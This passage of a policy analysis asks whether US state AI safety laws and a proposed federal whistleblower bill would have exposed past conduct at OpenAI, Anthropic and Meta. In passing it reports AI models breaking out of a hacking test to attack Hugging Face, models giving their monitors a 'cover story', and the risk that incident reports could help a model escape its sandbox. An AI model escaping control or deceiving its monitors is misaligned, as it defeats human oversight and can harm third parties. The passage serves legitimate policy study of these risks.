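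| The reasons for the firing and the missing report | None | No |
| OpenAI's plans of 2017 to 2019 | None | No |
| The 2023 break-in | Incident report | No |
| The Tumbler Ridge account | Incident report | No |
| The Hugging Face breach | Incident report | Probably not |
| Anthropic's books | Public documentation of training data | Perhaps |
| Meta's books | The same | Perhaps |

**Exit agreements.** California forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting certain dangers to officials. OpenAI's release already allowed such reports. It did ban public criticism, but the state laws for AI developers don't address that. The required yearly notice of their rights might have made some safety staff less afraid, but it would not have revealed the agreements.

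No state requires a company to spend a given share of its compute on safety, but a company must follow its own published framework. OpenAI would therefore have been legally bound by its 20% compute pledge if it had included the pledge in its framework. Auditors in Illinois would then have checked compliance every year, and OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of their findings. These requirements give companies a good reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks. The ban on misleading statements might have applied to OpenAI's 2024 claim that it was keeping the pledge, but the company could have answered that it made the claim in good faith and read the pledge differently.

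**The board.** The new laws require a developer to publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, when it deploys a new frontier model. If the India release had counted as deployment, OpenAI would have had to publish a report by November 2022, at least 18 months before the public heard about the missing review. But giving a model to another company mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, and OpenAI could have argued that Microsoft was running a test. The ChatGPT launch and the Startup Fund raise questions of corporate governance that these laws do not cover.

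The new laws might have helped the directors more than the public. California and Illinois require large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A company doesn't have to share a report with an officer who is the subject of it. McCauley heard about the India release in a hallway. A complaint through this channel could have reached all of the outside directors, if the employee believed that the release involved a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

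**The break-in and Tumbler Ridge.** The hacker took details from a discussion forum, not model weights, and nobody was hurt. At Tumbler Ridge, eight victims died and about 25 people were injured, below the threshold of 50. The model had not escaped anyone's control, and the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Even the EU's wider definition would not have required a report until after the deaths, and it probably would not cover an attack in Canada. A duty to tell the police about credible threats would have been more relevant, but none of these laws contains one.

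The Hugging Face breach is the only one that happened while California's law was in force. OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack, but it caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so deception is the only possible basis for a report. Whether that basis applies is debatable, because the models broke out during a test of their hacking skills, which may have been "designed to elicit" the behaviour. If the monitoring alert of 27 June had revealed a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 12 July, four days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Such reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public still wouldn't have known, and outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed one.

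Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said in November 2026 that models had given their monitors a "cover story". These cases may fit the definition better than anything in the table, depending on whether the models deceived people in ordinary internal use or in a test built to see if they would. Large developers must also send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential too.

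**The books.** Since January 2026, another California law, described in the preamble to SB 53, has required developers to post documentation about the data used to train their generative AI. The EU also requires a public summary of training data. If such rules had applied when Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, and the company had named its sources, readers could have learned about LibGen more than two years earlier. They would have learned very little from a vaguer entry, such as "publicly available collections of books". Neither rule would have covered books that Anthropic stored but never used for training.

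The state laws also do little to encourage the lawsuits that exposed much of this conduct. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties. These are at most $1 million per violation in California, and rise to at most $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no right for private parties to sue over violations. California does let employees sue over retaliation, so a whistleblower's lawsuit could still make documents public.

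### What the federal bill would add

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would cover all current and former employees and contractors, and they could not sign the protection away. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate the person with double back pay. To be protected, a person would need to report only a "substantial and specific danger", a violation of federal law, or a security lapse that could let others steal advanced AI.

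Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies fits the last category almost exactly. The bill protects reports to a supervisor or to someone else who works for the employer and has power to act, so a court might have had to decide whether an outside director counts as working for OpenAI. The bill would not have protected him for sharing a document with three outside researchers. Under the bill, the Meta engineer who was uneasy about torrenting could have gone to the Justice Department, because copyright law is federal and the bill requires only a reasonable belief that someone has broken federal law.

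The bill would protect insiders who report to Congress, but not those who go to the press. A senator who receives a report can hold a hearing or publish a letter, so insiders would have a lawful way to reach the public without relying on a journalist. The Superalignment researchers might have used this route, but they would have found it hard to show that a shortage of chips was a "specific" danger.

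*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups had endorsed the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment is not known to have become law by early December. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Jan Schakowsky's office, describes a separate October proposal to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The proposal might help with broken public promises, since the agency can act against companies that deceive consumers.

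Congress could also remove some of the existing duties. A House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them but would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Whether insiders and the public would gain or lose depends on which reporting duties the federal law includes.

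### The case for confidentiality

The exemptions from public records laws have a real purpose. In passing SB 53, the California Legislature warned that publishing incident reports could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. A report that explains how a model escaped its sandbox could help another model do the same. Companies would also write less useful reports if they expected competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers to read them.

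Privacy is another good reason for silence, as with the messages from the Tumbler Ridge account. Trade secrets are a weaker reason than companies often suggest, because the laws let companies black out sensitive passages in published documents. Companies must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the originals for five years. OpenAI could have published the percentage of its compute that went to safety research without revealing how many chips it had.

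The best argument for confidentiality may be that people need to disagree freely at work. If employees expect every message to be used as evidence, some will stop writing down their doubts. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email and WilmerHale delivered its findings orally, which made the firing harder to investigate later. But a company can keep internal debate confidential without imposing a lifetime ban on criticism or misleading its own directors.

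Regulators can publish totals without exposing the details. California's emergency services office must produce anonymised annual reports on critical safety incidents from January 2027. New York's start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. After a year like 2026, even a total of zero would show either that the incidents in the news did not meet the definition or that companies had not reported them. The individual reports have no set publication date. Publishing them after, say, two years would give companies time to fix most security holes, and much of the known conduct stayed hidden for longer than that.
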